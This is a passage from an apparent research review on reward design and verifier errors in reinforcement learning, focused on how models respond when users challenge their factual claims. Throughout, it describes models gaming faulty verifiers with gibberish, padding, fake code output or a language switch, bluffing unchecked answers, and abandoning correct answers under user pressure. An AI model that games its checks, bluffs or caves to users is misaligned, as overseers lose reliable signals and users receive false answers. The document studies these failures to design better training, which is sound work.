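The calculation above assumes that errors are random, meaning that a reply's chance of passing depends only on whether it is correct. Some of VeriScore's errors are nearly random, such as those that arise when it splits the same answer differently on different runs. Others are systematic, meaning that they depend on the question or the wording of the reply, and repeating the check doesn't remove them. For example, if no page mentions that Otto von Königslow played the solo part in 1866, the verifier will reject his name every time.

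GRPO compares replies to the same question, so *J* has to be positive on each question, not just on average. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the verifier passes 95% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones on 90 of them. On the other ten, the only relevant page contains a mistake, so the verifier always passes the wrong reply and fails the right one. *J* averages 0.71 across the set, close to what VeriScore achieved in the audit, but it is −1 on those ten questions, where training would teach the model to give up the correct claim.

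A model can also change its replies so that the checker makes more errors in its favour, so error rates measured before training may not hold. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time, and trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

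| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts any reply that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
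| Accepts any reply that contains "python" | Collapse to near zero |

The models could learn to get around systematic false rejections. When the checker rejected replies in English, the Qwen model answered in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. False acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every reply passed by about step 50, so the rewards in each group were equal and learning stopped.

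"Certainly" and "python" led to different results because the models associated them with different behaviour. A model put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, which was mostly correct, but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", which is each reply's advantage under the perfect checker, averaged over the replies that contain the pattern. Rewarding a pattern that is common at the start tends to cause collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive.

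The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues restricted this to one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse. This was probably because the model learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

Conditional advantage suggests that the most dangerous verifier errors in a dispute would be those that reward a common but usually wrong pattern, which led to collapse in the arithmetic experiments. A verifier would make this kind of error if it tended to pass replies that open with an apology, perhaps because they go on to state several safe facts. Such replies are common, and they are usually wrong when the first answer was right.

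A search-backed verifier's false rejections may also do more harm than those in the table, where models could still get the right answer accepted by giving it in another language or format. If no page documents a true claim, no wording of it will pass, so the model can only learn to leave it out. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in some field, training on that field can at best plateau.

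### Correct replies and hacks among the accepted ones

Every accepted reply earns the same reward, whether or not it is correct, so the average reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides accepted replies into correct ones and incorrect ones, which it calls "hacks". Suppose that acceptance rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of hacks among accepted replies rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by a third, but the share of all replies that are correct falls from 54% to 48%.

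They identify two processes that determine whether the hacked share grows. First, hacks that are already common contribute more to each update, which makes them more common. Second, reinforcing the traits that distinguish correct replies from rejected ones may also make hacks more likely. For example, a model that earns rewards for firmly stating correct facts may start to state all its claims more firmly, including false ones that the verifier accepts. The second process can also make hacks less likely and outweigh the first, so the hacked share doesn't always grow.

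Moya and colleagues then prove that no method can tell from the training log alone whether the verifier has accepted hacks. A complete log of prompts, replies and verdicts would look the same whether every accepted reply was correct or some were hacks. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct replies rarer. Someone has to supply the true labels for at least some accepted replies. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. When the researchers audited some accepted replies and used the resulting labels to correct the updates, hacks became rarer and correct replies more common.

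The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct reply, whereas search-backed verifiers reject some. Dropping the assumption wouldn't make the log more informative, since rejected replies would then be ambiguous too. But a search-backed verifier can also store the passages it retrieved, and a careful reader may notice that a passage doesn't support the claim. This provides new information about correctness, though it won't help if the passage itself is wrong.

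### Rewards that overlook padding

Most real verifiers have several faults at once. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) isolates these faults with a task that has an exact answer for each step. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and a model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, then score an explanation on whether it cites the right features and no others.

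They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this exact score and with faulty versions of it. Before training, they measured each version's "selection error", which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The model's true score started at 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Reward | Selection error | True score after training |
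|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Only checks the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks whether the explanation includes the right features | 13% | 0.69 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 31% | 0.64 |

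The third and fourth rewards don't penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one explanation it cited eight features when three determined the decision. In the first run with the third reward, the trained model scored 0.94 on that reward, while its true score had fallen to 0.67. The reward for the decision alone failed because almost every reply passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal.

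Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. In the first set of runs, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same selection error. In ten later runs with other models and software, the third reward again left the model worse than the exact score did. The loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the first set, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

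These results partly answer Egashira and colleagues, who found that error rates measured in advance didn't predict the outcome. Selection error depends on how a verifier ranks pairs of replies, which is closer to what GRPO uses. In another run, a language model used as the verifier had a selection error of 9% and did no measurable harm.

Like the third reward, factual precision doesn't penalize evasion, which is consistent with the filler that appeared when researchers trained on factual rewards. A true but evasive reply gets the same full marks for precision as "Bruch wrote it", which counts as half an error.

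When the verifier used an outdated set of rules with one rule missing, the trained model still scored 0.88 and 0.84, because the verifier ranked most explanations correctly. This result probably doesn't carry over to factual claims under challenge. When a user correctly says that a guideline has changed, an outdated verifier would rank the old claim above the correct one.

### Language models as verifiers

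Researchers planted most of the errors in these experiments, but models also find errors that nobody planted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a two-part checker. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning the small model raised its recall on a fixed test from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

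The fine-tuned verifier was a worse reward than the original, although it was more accurate on the fixed test. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while answer accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, began to fall steeply. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The original verifier caused no such collapse. Another verifier, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, also continued to agree with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

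A verifier may accept "{" without the model learning to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which patterns a model would exploit by multiplying how often it produced each pattern before training by how often the verifier wrongly accepted it, a product they call exposure. The starting model almost never produced such patterns, so they planted 14 of them through fine-tuning. A pattern took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. The verifier's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six of those 12 runs. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers also poorly predicted which loopholes a model would exploit.

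Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. On these, a reply that the verifier wrongly accepts is often the only one in its group to be rewarded, so its advantage is about 2.6 times what it would be on an easy question. The equivalent in a dispute would be a question the model rarely answers correctly. A model also doesn't need to discover caving by chance, as it would "{". The small Qwen model in Lee's study already caved on 13.6% of its right answers, so even an uncommon verifier error that favours caving could have high exposure.

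In *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, a language model judged the text that an agent wrote to complete a search task. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill this text with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept it by mistake. The researchers stopped this by adding a style check. Binary RAR's judge reads the whole reply, while VeriScore's judge sees only the claims extracted from it. This gives VeriScore some protection against such tricks, although its extractor still has to read the reply.

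More ordinary errors can also accumulate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. A language model judged each answer item by item against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The study compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76–82% of items, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

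Every 25 steps, they looked at the items that the training verifier had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak verifier, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false, even though the verifier matched the panel's judgments on about four in five items at the start. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They credited an item when the answer covered only part of it (36% of cases), merely implied it (35%), or mentioned something related (29%). The earlier audits found similar mistakes in some search-backed verifiers.

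Mahmoud and colleagues show that even an accurate verifier can train the wrong behaviour if it checks the wrong thing. When the panel judged medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong verifier on 78% of questions. Factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors. A factual verifier does penalise errors, so this decline may not carry over. However, it can still train the wrong behaviour if it checks every claim in a reply but not whether the reply addresses the user's objection.

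### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

Even a checker that never makes mistakes can teach a model to make unfounded claims if the model is also rewarded for answers that the checker can't test. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which was rewarded without a check, even when the function was buggy.

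Let the bluff earn *b*, and let an honest attempt earn *r* with probability *p*, the chance that the model finds a working input. In a group that contains both, GRPO favours the honest attempt if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so a confirmed bug had to pay at least 1.36 times as much as the bluff. Across seven setups, which included logic puzzles and school mathematics with the option to answer "I don't know", no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in habitual bluffing. Many runs below 1 did. (The researchers used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it moves the threshold.)

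Just below the threshold, the case the title refers to, bluffing becomes more common at first, but honest attempts also improve with practice. If *p* rises fast enough, honesty recovers before the honest attempts disappear. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95 in one logic task, all four models trained with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. When search results can't confirm a true claim however the model words it, a search-backed verifier gives the model no more incentive to improve than the lottery does.

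A model can bluff in a similar way during a dispute. Binary RAR would probably give "You may be right, accounts differ" the same reward as naming Bruch. Here *r* equals *b*, so the evasive reply is the better choice whenever naming Bruch carries any risk. The same comparison determines how sure a model must be before holding a claim is the better choice. Binary RAR's KL penalty limits the effect, and these experiments may not be a good guide to a run with such a penalty.

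Making the reward for the honest answer much larger isn't a safe solution. When *pr*/*b* was 3, two code models began to call working functions buggy. During training, the share of correct functions they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. Updates on one kind of question had also changed the answers to the other kind. By analogy, a large bonus for admitting mistakes might make an assistant give up correct claims, and a large bonus for holding claims might make it keep false ones. Both possibilities would have to be tested in conversation, since all the models here had under four billion parameters and none faced a challenge from a user.

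The bluffing models still had the relevant information. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training, and it could still separate the two kinds of question afterwards. An assistant that has learned to cave may likewise still represent the right answer. If so, a better reward could get it to stand by that answer again without reteaching the facts.

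### Testing a verifier before and during training

Before training, a trainer can measure selection error on the kind of replies the reward will have to rank. For several hundred questions with gold answers, the trainer would write one reply that holds the correct claim, one that caves, one that hedges and one that changes the subject, then count how often the verifier scores a worse reply higher. *Gaia2* used a related test, altering correct actions in ways known to preserve or destroy correctness and checking whether the verifier's verdict changed accordingly. For a factual verifier, changing Bremen to Leipzig should change the verdict, but changing the sentence structure should not. The trainer should also sample the starting model's replies, because Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that a rare error matters most if it favours something the model already does often.

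During training, the most direct safeguard is to check replies with a stronger verifier that never supplies the reward. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the replies to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which exposed the gibberish. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure is more sensitive because it covers only what the training verifier has newly begun to accept. Checking 300 disputed claims with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $350 per checkpoint. DeepFact-Eval also makes mistakes, so growing disagreement between it and the training verifier is a better warning sign than any single score.

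To check facts, the second verifier needs different evidence as well as a better model. If both verifiers read the same search results, both may accept the same mistaken page, and their agreement will not be evidence that the claim is true. The mathematical studies didn't face this problem, because every judge could compare the answer with a reliable reference. A trainer could give the second verifier another search engine or a curated collection, and ask people to research a sample of accepted replies independently.

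Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second verifier. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. To use this signal for disputes, a trainer would need to replace the rubric with something like a statement of the correct answer and how to defend it, and nobody has shown that the signal would still work.

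If the second verifier reveals a problem, a trainer can mix in questions with gold answers. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with the perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten overcame most of the harm in the runs that had reached a plateau, but the "python" run still collapsed unless they used it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the pattern that the faulty checker had wrongly accepted and learned to give correct answers alongside it. Similarly, an assistant in a dispute might correctly hold to Bruch and still add five irrelevant facts about the concerto.

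## How models behave when users challenge a fact

A trainer needs to know how often models give up right answers or fix wrong ones when challenged, before any special training, to judge which verifier errors matter most. Two studies from 2023 were among the first to measure this behavior. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in several assistants and traced it partly to human preferences for agreement. Laban and colleagues, in the FlipFlop experiment, asked models "Are you sure?" and found that they often changed their answers and became less accurate. Lee points out that such studies mostly count the right answers that models abandon and seldom report how often the same challenge makes a model fix a mistake.

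### Caving and correcting after "Are you sure?"

Lee measured both in four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OLMo 2 7B. Each model first picked one of four options in a multiple-choice question. The user then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", regardless of whether the answer was right, and the model wrote a free reply before picking again. The questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lee limited the length of the reply, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and this limit made a large difference:

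| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Caving | Correcting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
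| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

The Qwen models' gains with long replies are statistically significant. Of the losses with short replies, only Qwen3-8B's is significant. The changes for OLMo 2 could be due to chance.

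A short limit on reply length cuts off most replies before the model has finished reasoning. In a run with a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers when it finished its reply and 19.3% when it didn't, although the questions that needed longer replies may also have been harder. Guessing can't explain the results with long replies, because a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked one of the other three options at random would correct only 33%. A trainer who keeps replies short to make them easier to verify could therefore suppress corrections. It would be safer to let the model reason at length and give the verifier only the final reply.

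The tone of a reply poorly predicted whether the model would change its answer. OLMo 2 opened 80% of its long replies to the MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 20% of its right answers. Uncertainty explains only part of why models abandon right answers, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of those to which it had assigned at least 90% probability. A system prompt telling that model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

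Lee also examined whether caving and correcting come from a single tendency to change answers. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations learned to distinguish the wrong answers the model kept from those it corrected. The same classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but it didn't help when they were long. Training may therefore be able to reduce caving without reducing correcting if the model has room to reason.

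To train a model to keep its right answers under challenge and withdraw its wrong ones, the trainer has to know which answers are right. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations towards keeping only its right answers, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. When the steering relied on a fairly good estimate of which answers were right, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. Lee tested this mostly on replies without reasoning, but the gap suggests how much a reliable outside check could add.

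### The accuracy at which a challenge stops helping

With first-answer accuracy *a*, correcting rate *c* and caving rate *k*, a challenge raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ak*. Adding *ac* to both sides gives *c* > *a*(*c* + *k*), so a challenge helps when

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, the threshold was 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76.1%. Its first answers were 66.0% accurate, which is below the threshold, so the challenge helped. Out of 1,000 questions, it abandoned about 90 of its 660 right answers and corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong ones, a net gain of 57 right answers. OLMo 2's threshold on ARC was 74.2%, below its first-answer accuracy of 76.6%, and the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

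A more accurate model has more right answers to lose. If Qwen3-4B answered 95% of questions correctly at first and kept the same caving and correcting rates, the challenge would lower its accuracy by 10.8 points. To avoid any drop, it would have to cave on no more than 2.3% of its right answers instead of 13.6%.

Lee's user challenged every answer, but real users probably object more often to wrong ones. If so, *a* should be the share of challenged answers that are right. In the earlier example of an assistant that is right 90% of the time, only 69% of the challenged answers are right. With Qwen3-4B's rates, accuracy on those answers would rise by 3.9 points, whereas challenging every answer would lower accuracy by 7.9 points. How much caving a trainer can tolerate therefore depends on how often users' objections are justified, which a test that challenges every answer doesn't measure.

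### Bare challenges to short factual answers

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that a bare challenge did much more harm than good. The study separates what the user does, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the user names. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B gave brief answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. The next message from the user then had these effects:

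| User's message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 of 119 (4%) | 0 of 81 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 71 of 119 (60%) | 12 of 81 (15%) |
| Names a wrong answer | 77 of 119 (65%) | 1 of 81 (1%) |
| Names the right answer | 10 of 119 (8%) | 57 of 81 (70%) |

After the bare objection, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30.0%. At these rates of losing and gaining right answers, a challenge would help only a model that was right less than 20% of the time. Tran concludes that bare challenges make right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones, although the model did correct 12 of its 81 wrong answers.

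Three differences in design probably explain why Lee's models corrected so many more mistakes. First, Tran asked for brief answers without reasoning. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its mistakes, which is close to Tran's 15%. Second, a multiple-choice question always displays the right answer, and Tran's model corrected most of its mistakes once the user named the right answer. Third, a model can reason its way to the answer on some MMLU questions, but it usually has to remember the answer to a trivia question.

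The scoring may explain some of the difference in caving. Lee's models had to choose an option at the end, while Tran's could withdraw an answer without offering another. Tran's scoring counts any reply without an accepted answer as wrong, so it doesn't separate abstention from caving.

The wording of an objection also affects how often models appear to withdraw a claim. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares five versions of each kind of objection. Models appeared to abandon their answers in 0.9% of cases with one wording and in 25–30% with three others, none of which asked the model to reconsider or double-check. But between 50% and 99% of these apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were replies that disputed something in the user's message. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might answer that it had no friends.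 A trainer who counted such replies as caving would be trying to fix a problem that was partly a grading error.

Tran's test is closer than Lee's to an ordinary factual dispute, in which the user asks an open question without listing possible answers. It also shows that some mistakes are hard to correct. When the user kept asking for the answer until the fifth turn, Qwen2.5-7B corrected only two of its 81 wrong answers. Starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user let it abstain, it abstained on 94% of the wrong answers and on 62% of the right ones it had kept.

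New information worked better. Tran gave four models one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67–76% of their persistent mistakes when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made them abandon 22–70% of the right answers they had previously kept. An assistant that searches after a challenge could therefore correct more mistakes than an assistant that only reconsiders, but a search result without the answer could make it abandon a correct claim. Tran's models had at most 32 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so newer assistants may make better use of both objections and evidence.

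Training a model to resist one kind of challenge may not help it resist another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares messages that only express doubt with messages in which the user states an answer. Models relied on substantially different attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text, for the two kinds of message. Several of the heads involved when the user only expressed doubt encoded the original right answer and appeared to suppress it. If this holds more widely, a model that has learned to resist a wrong answer the user states could still give in to "Are you sure?"

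### Arguments and sources

Users who name another answer often give a reason for it, and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that reason matters. Eight current models answered 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, the user pushed another answer or opinion three times. In one version the user only repeated it, and in twelve others the user added a logical fallacy or an emotional appeal. When the question had a known answer, the pushed answer was always wrong.

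Fallacies and emotional appeals persuaded the models no more than plain repetition did. Across all the questions, the models had adopted the user's position by the end of 15.0% of conversations with repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. In 84% of the conversations that ended this way, the model first gave in after the first push.

How hard the user's claim was to check mattered far more. Models adopted the wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about common and clinical facts. For logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue contradicted the user's answer and 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Models gave in on 35.5% of the harder puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those they could, so most concessions came from models that had no reliable answer of their own.

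The 1.3% is far below the 65% of right answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave up when Tran's user named a wrong one, but the newer models are larger and the facts were better known. If current models rarely concede such facts, a factual reward can improve them mainly on claims they know less well. Those claims are also more likely to be poorly documented, and verifiers make more mistakes when documentation is poor. The best training examples are probably facts that a model remembers poorly but a search can easily confirm. The city where Joachim premiered Bruch's revised concerto may be one such fact.

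Models should change their answers when given good evidence, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests whether they do. It attributes the same claim to the user, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed their answers more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was only the user's belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. However, most of them were nearly as easily persuaded when the user merely said that a lookup tool had returned the claim as when the tool had actually returned it. A user could therefore persuade most of these models by inventing a lookup result.

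This seems to conflict with the finding that appeals to authority add nothing to repetition. The difference may come from the questions. The study of sources used hard multiple-choice questions, and the claim supported the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. A model may be influenced more by who supports an answer when it is unsure.

The same study shows why a low caving rate can be misleading. The researchers added questions that the models had answered wrongly and had the user or a source suggest the right answer. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. System prompts meant to reduce sycophancy made models less likely to accept both wrong and right suggestions. A trainer therefore has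 to include objections with sound evidence in the tests, or a model that has only become more stubborn will appear to have improved.

### Four rounds of pressure on medical answers

Models that withstand one objection may still give in to a series of them. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released by the end of 2025 in conversations with four increasingly forceful objections. The user first expressed mild confusion, then insisted or brought up a misconception, then cited personal experience, and finally questioned the AI's credibility. The test used 1,000 questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on medical research, and 897 that required a diagnosis.

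| Model | Research answers kept after one objection | Research answers kept after four | Diagnoses kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.7% | 49.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 17.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4% | 15.5% | 16.1% |

Part of the difference between the two sets may come from the grading. A move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, but a diagnosis counted as changed only if the new reply contradicted the old one. A model could therefore hedge about a diagnosis without being marked as changing it.

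On the research questions, GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. The second figure includes any change from one wrong answer to another, such as from "yes" to "maybe". If no answer changed back, GPT-5's accuracy would have fallen from 70.9% to 28% even if every wrong answer it changed had become right. Several other models were also more likely to change right answers than wrong ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. Kim and colleagues counted only the first change, so some models may have returned to their original answer later.

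These results are consistent with the low concession rate on common facts, because the research questions require a judgment about evidence and none of the ten models got more than about three-quarters of them right at first. The results also show that a reward based on the reply to a single challenge may not test how a model behaves in later rounds.

### Training on checkable problems

A factual verifier would add little if training in mathematics and code already taught models when to hold an answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this question by testing open models at each stage of their training. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, went through supervised training on example replies, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers asked the models 500 mathematics and 500 medical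 questions. A language model then wrote an objection to each answer, pushing for a wrong answer if the tested model had been right and for the right one if it had been wrong.

| Model and stage | Caving, mathematics | Caving, medicine | Caving, overall | Correcting, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 before verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 82.2% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| OLMo 3 after | 60.6% | 81.6% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
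| Tülu 3 before verifiable rewards | 23.0% | 69.9% | 45.1% | 78.5% |
| Tülu 3 after | 24.6% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 76.4% |

OLMo 3's overall rate of caving rose by 4.1 points, and the whole rise came from mathematics, the subject in which a program can most easily check the answers. Tülu 3's rate rose slightly, which could be chance. OLMo 3 also agreed with users' opinions more often, going from 81.8% before the final stage to 93.5% after it. A reward for solving problems doesn't directly teach a model to keep its solution when a user objects, unless the training conversations include objections.

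These results don't establish that verifiable rewards caused the increases. The final stage changed the training prompts and the amount of training as well as the reward, and no comparison model went through the same stage with a different reward. The caving rate also covers only questions the model first answered correctly. If training led OLMo 3 to solve more problems, its answers to the newly solved ones may have been its least secure.

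The test also provides little evidence about how models respond to challenges that don't suggest an answer, because every objection named one. Some objections added an invented explanation or a fake citation. Half came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer in that conversation. In those cases, "caving" means that the model answered correctly without the user's claim and wrongly with it. The high correcting rates also overstate how well models correct their own errors, because the user supplied the right answer.

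Much of the caving appeared before preference training. After supervised training alone, OLMo 3 caved in 60.5% of cases and Tülu 3 in 50.9%. Preference training then raised the rate by 3.3 points in OLMo 3 and lowered it by 5.8 in Tülu 3. Removing preferences for agreement would probably leave most of the caving in these models, although such preferences can still make a model more sycophantic, as Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts.

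Results from a third model, SmolLM3, suggest that practice in reasoning may transfer unevenly. After training on reasoning examples, it gave in to the user in only 8.2% of the mathematics cases but 69.6% of the medical ones. Later supervised training brought the mathematics figure back up to 37.0%. This evidence is only indirect, because the training on reasoning examples was not reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The gap is plausible, though, because a model can redo a disputed calculation, but rethinking doesn't help much with a medical fact it never learned.

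Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which optimising for reasoning made models more resistant to users. When Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave two of their eight models the maximum amount of reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the nearly 1,200 completed conversations about puzzles and equations. The share of harder puzzles that one of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved at its first attempt rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. Training on checkable problems could therefore make a model less likely to give in to users on questions it can work out, but it would still need to remember or look up a fact such as the name of a soloist in 1866.

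*Where and What to Reward?* compares the two kinds of training more directly, though it measures the quality of single replies rather than behaviour under challenge. The researchers trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and another trained on everyday requests, with a reward model scoring its replies.

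| Training | Mathematics test | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Everyday requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. Both kinds of training improved mathematical ability about equally. Models may likewise need specific training in how to respond to objections, although this experiment isn't enough to show that. The conversational gains also came from a reward model, which may favour agreement.

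The order of training mattered too. When the researchers followed conversational training with mathematics, the AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2% to 52.2%. Later training can undo part of the gains from earlier training, so a trainer who has reduced caving should test for it again after the final stage.

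## Designing the reward for the reply to a challenge

None of the training runs with search-backed verifiers included a user who challenges the model's claims. Trainers therefore have to design the reward for such cases from arithmetic and from experiments on other tasks, mostly mathematics, code and questions with gold answers. Most of the conclusions in this section are inferences from those two sources.

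### What the verifier should judge

Suppose the assistant correctly says that Bruch wrote the concerto, and the user replies, "No, it was Brahms." The verifier could check the disputed claim (Bruch wrote it), the user's counterclaim (Brahms wrote it), or every claim in the assistant's second reply.

Existing factual rewards score the whole reply, so they can favour a reply that wrongly gives in to a challenge over one that correctly defends the claim. Under the precision term *S*/(*T* + 1) from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a reply that wrongly credits Brahms with the concerto and adds six true facts about it has six supported claims out of seven and scores 6/8, or 0.75. A reply that correctly says Bruch wrote the concerto and conducted its first performance in 1866 has two supported claims out of two and scores 2/3, or 0.67. All nine verdicts are right, so a more accurate verifier would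 not help. In general, a reply that gives in with one false claim and *n* true ones scores *n*/(*n* + 2), and a correct defence with *m* claims scores *m*/(*m* + 1), so giving in scores higher whenever *n* is more than twice *m*.

A relevance bonus of 0.1 would raise the short defence to 0.77, but the caving reply would score 0.78 without the bonus if it added a seventh true fact, and it might receive the bonus too. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training, the starting model acted as the judge and compared each reply with one of its own. If that model tends to give in to users, its own reply may also credit Brahms, and it may not penalise the concession.

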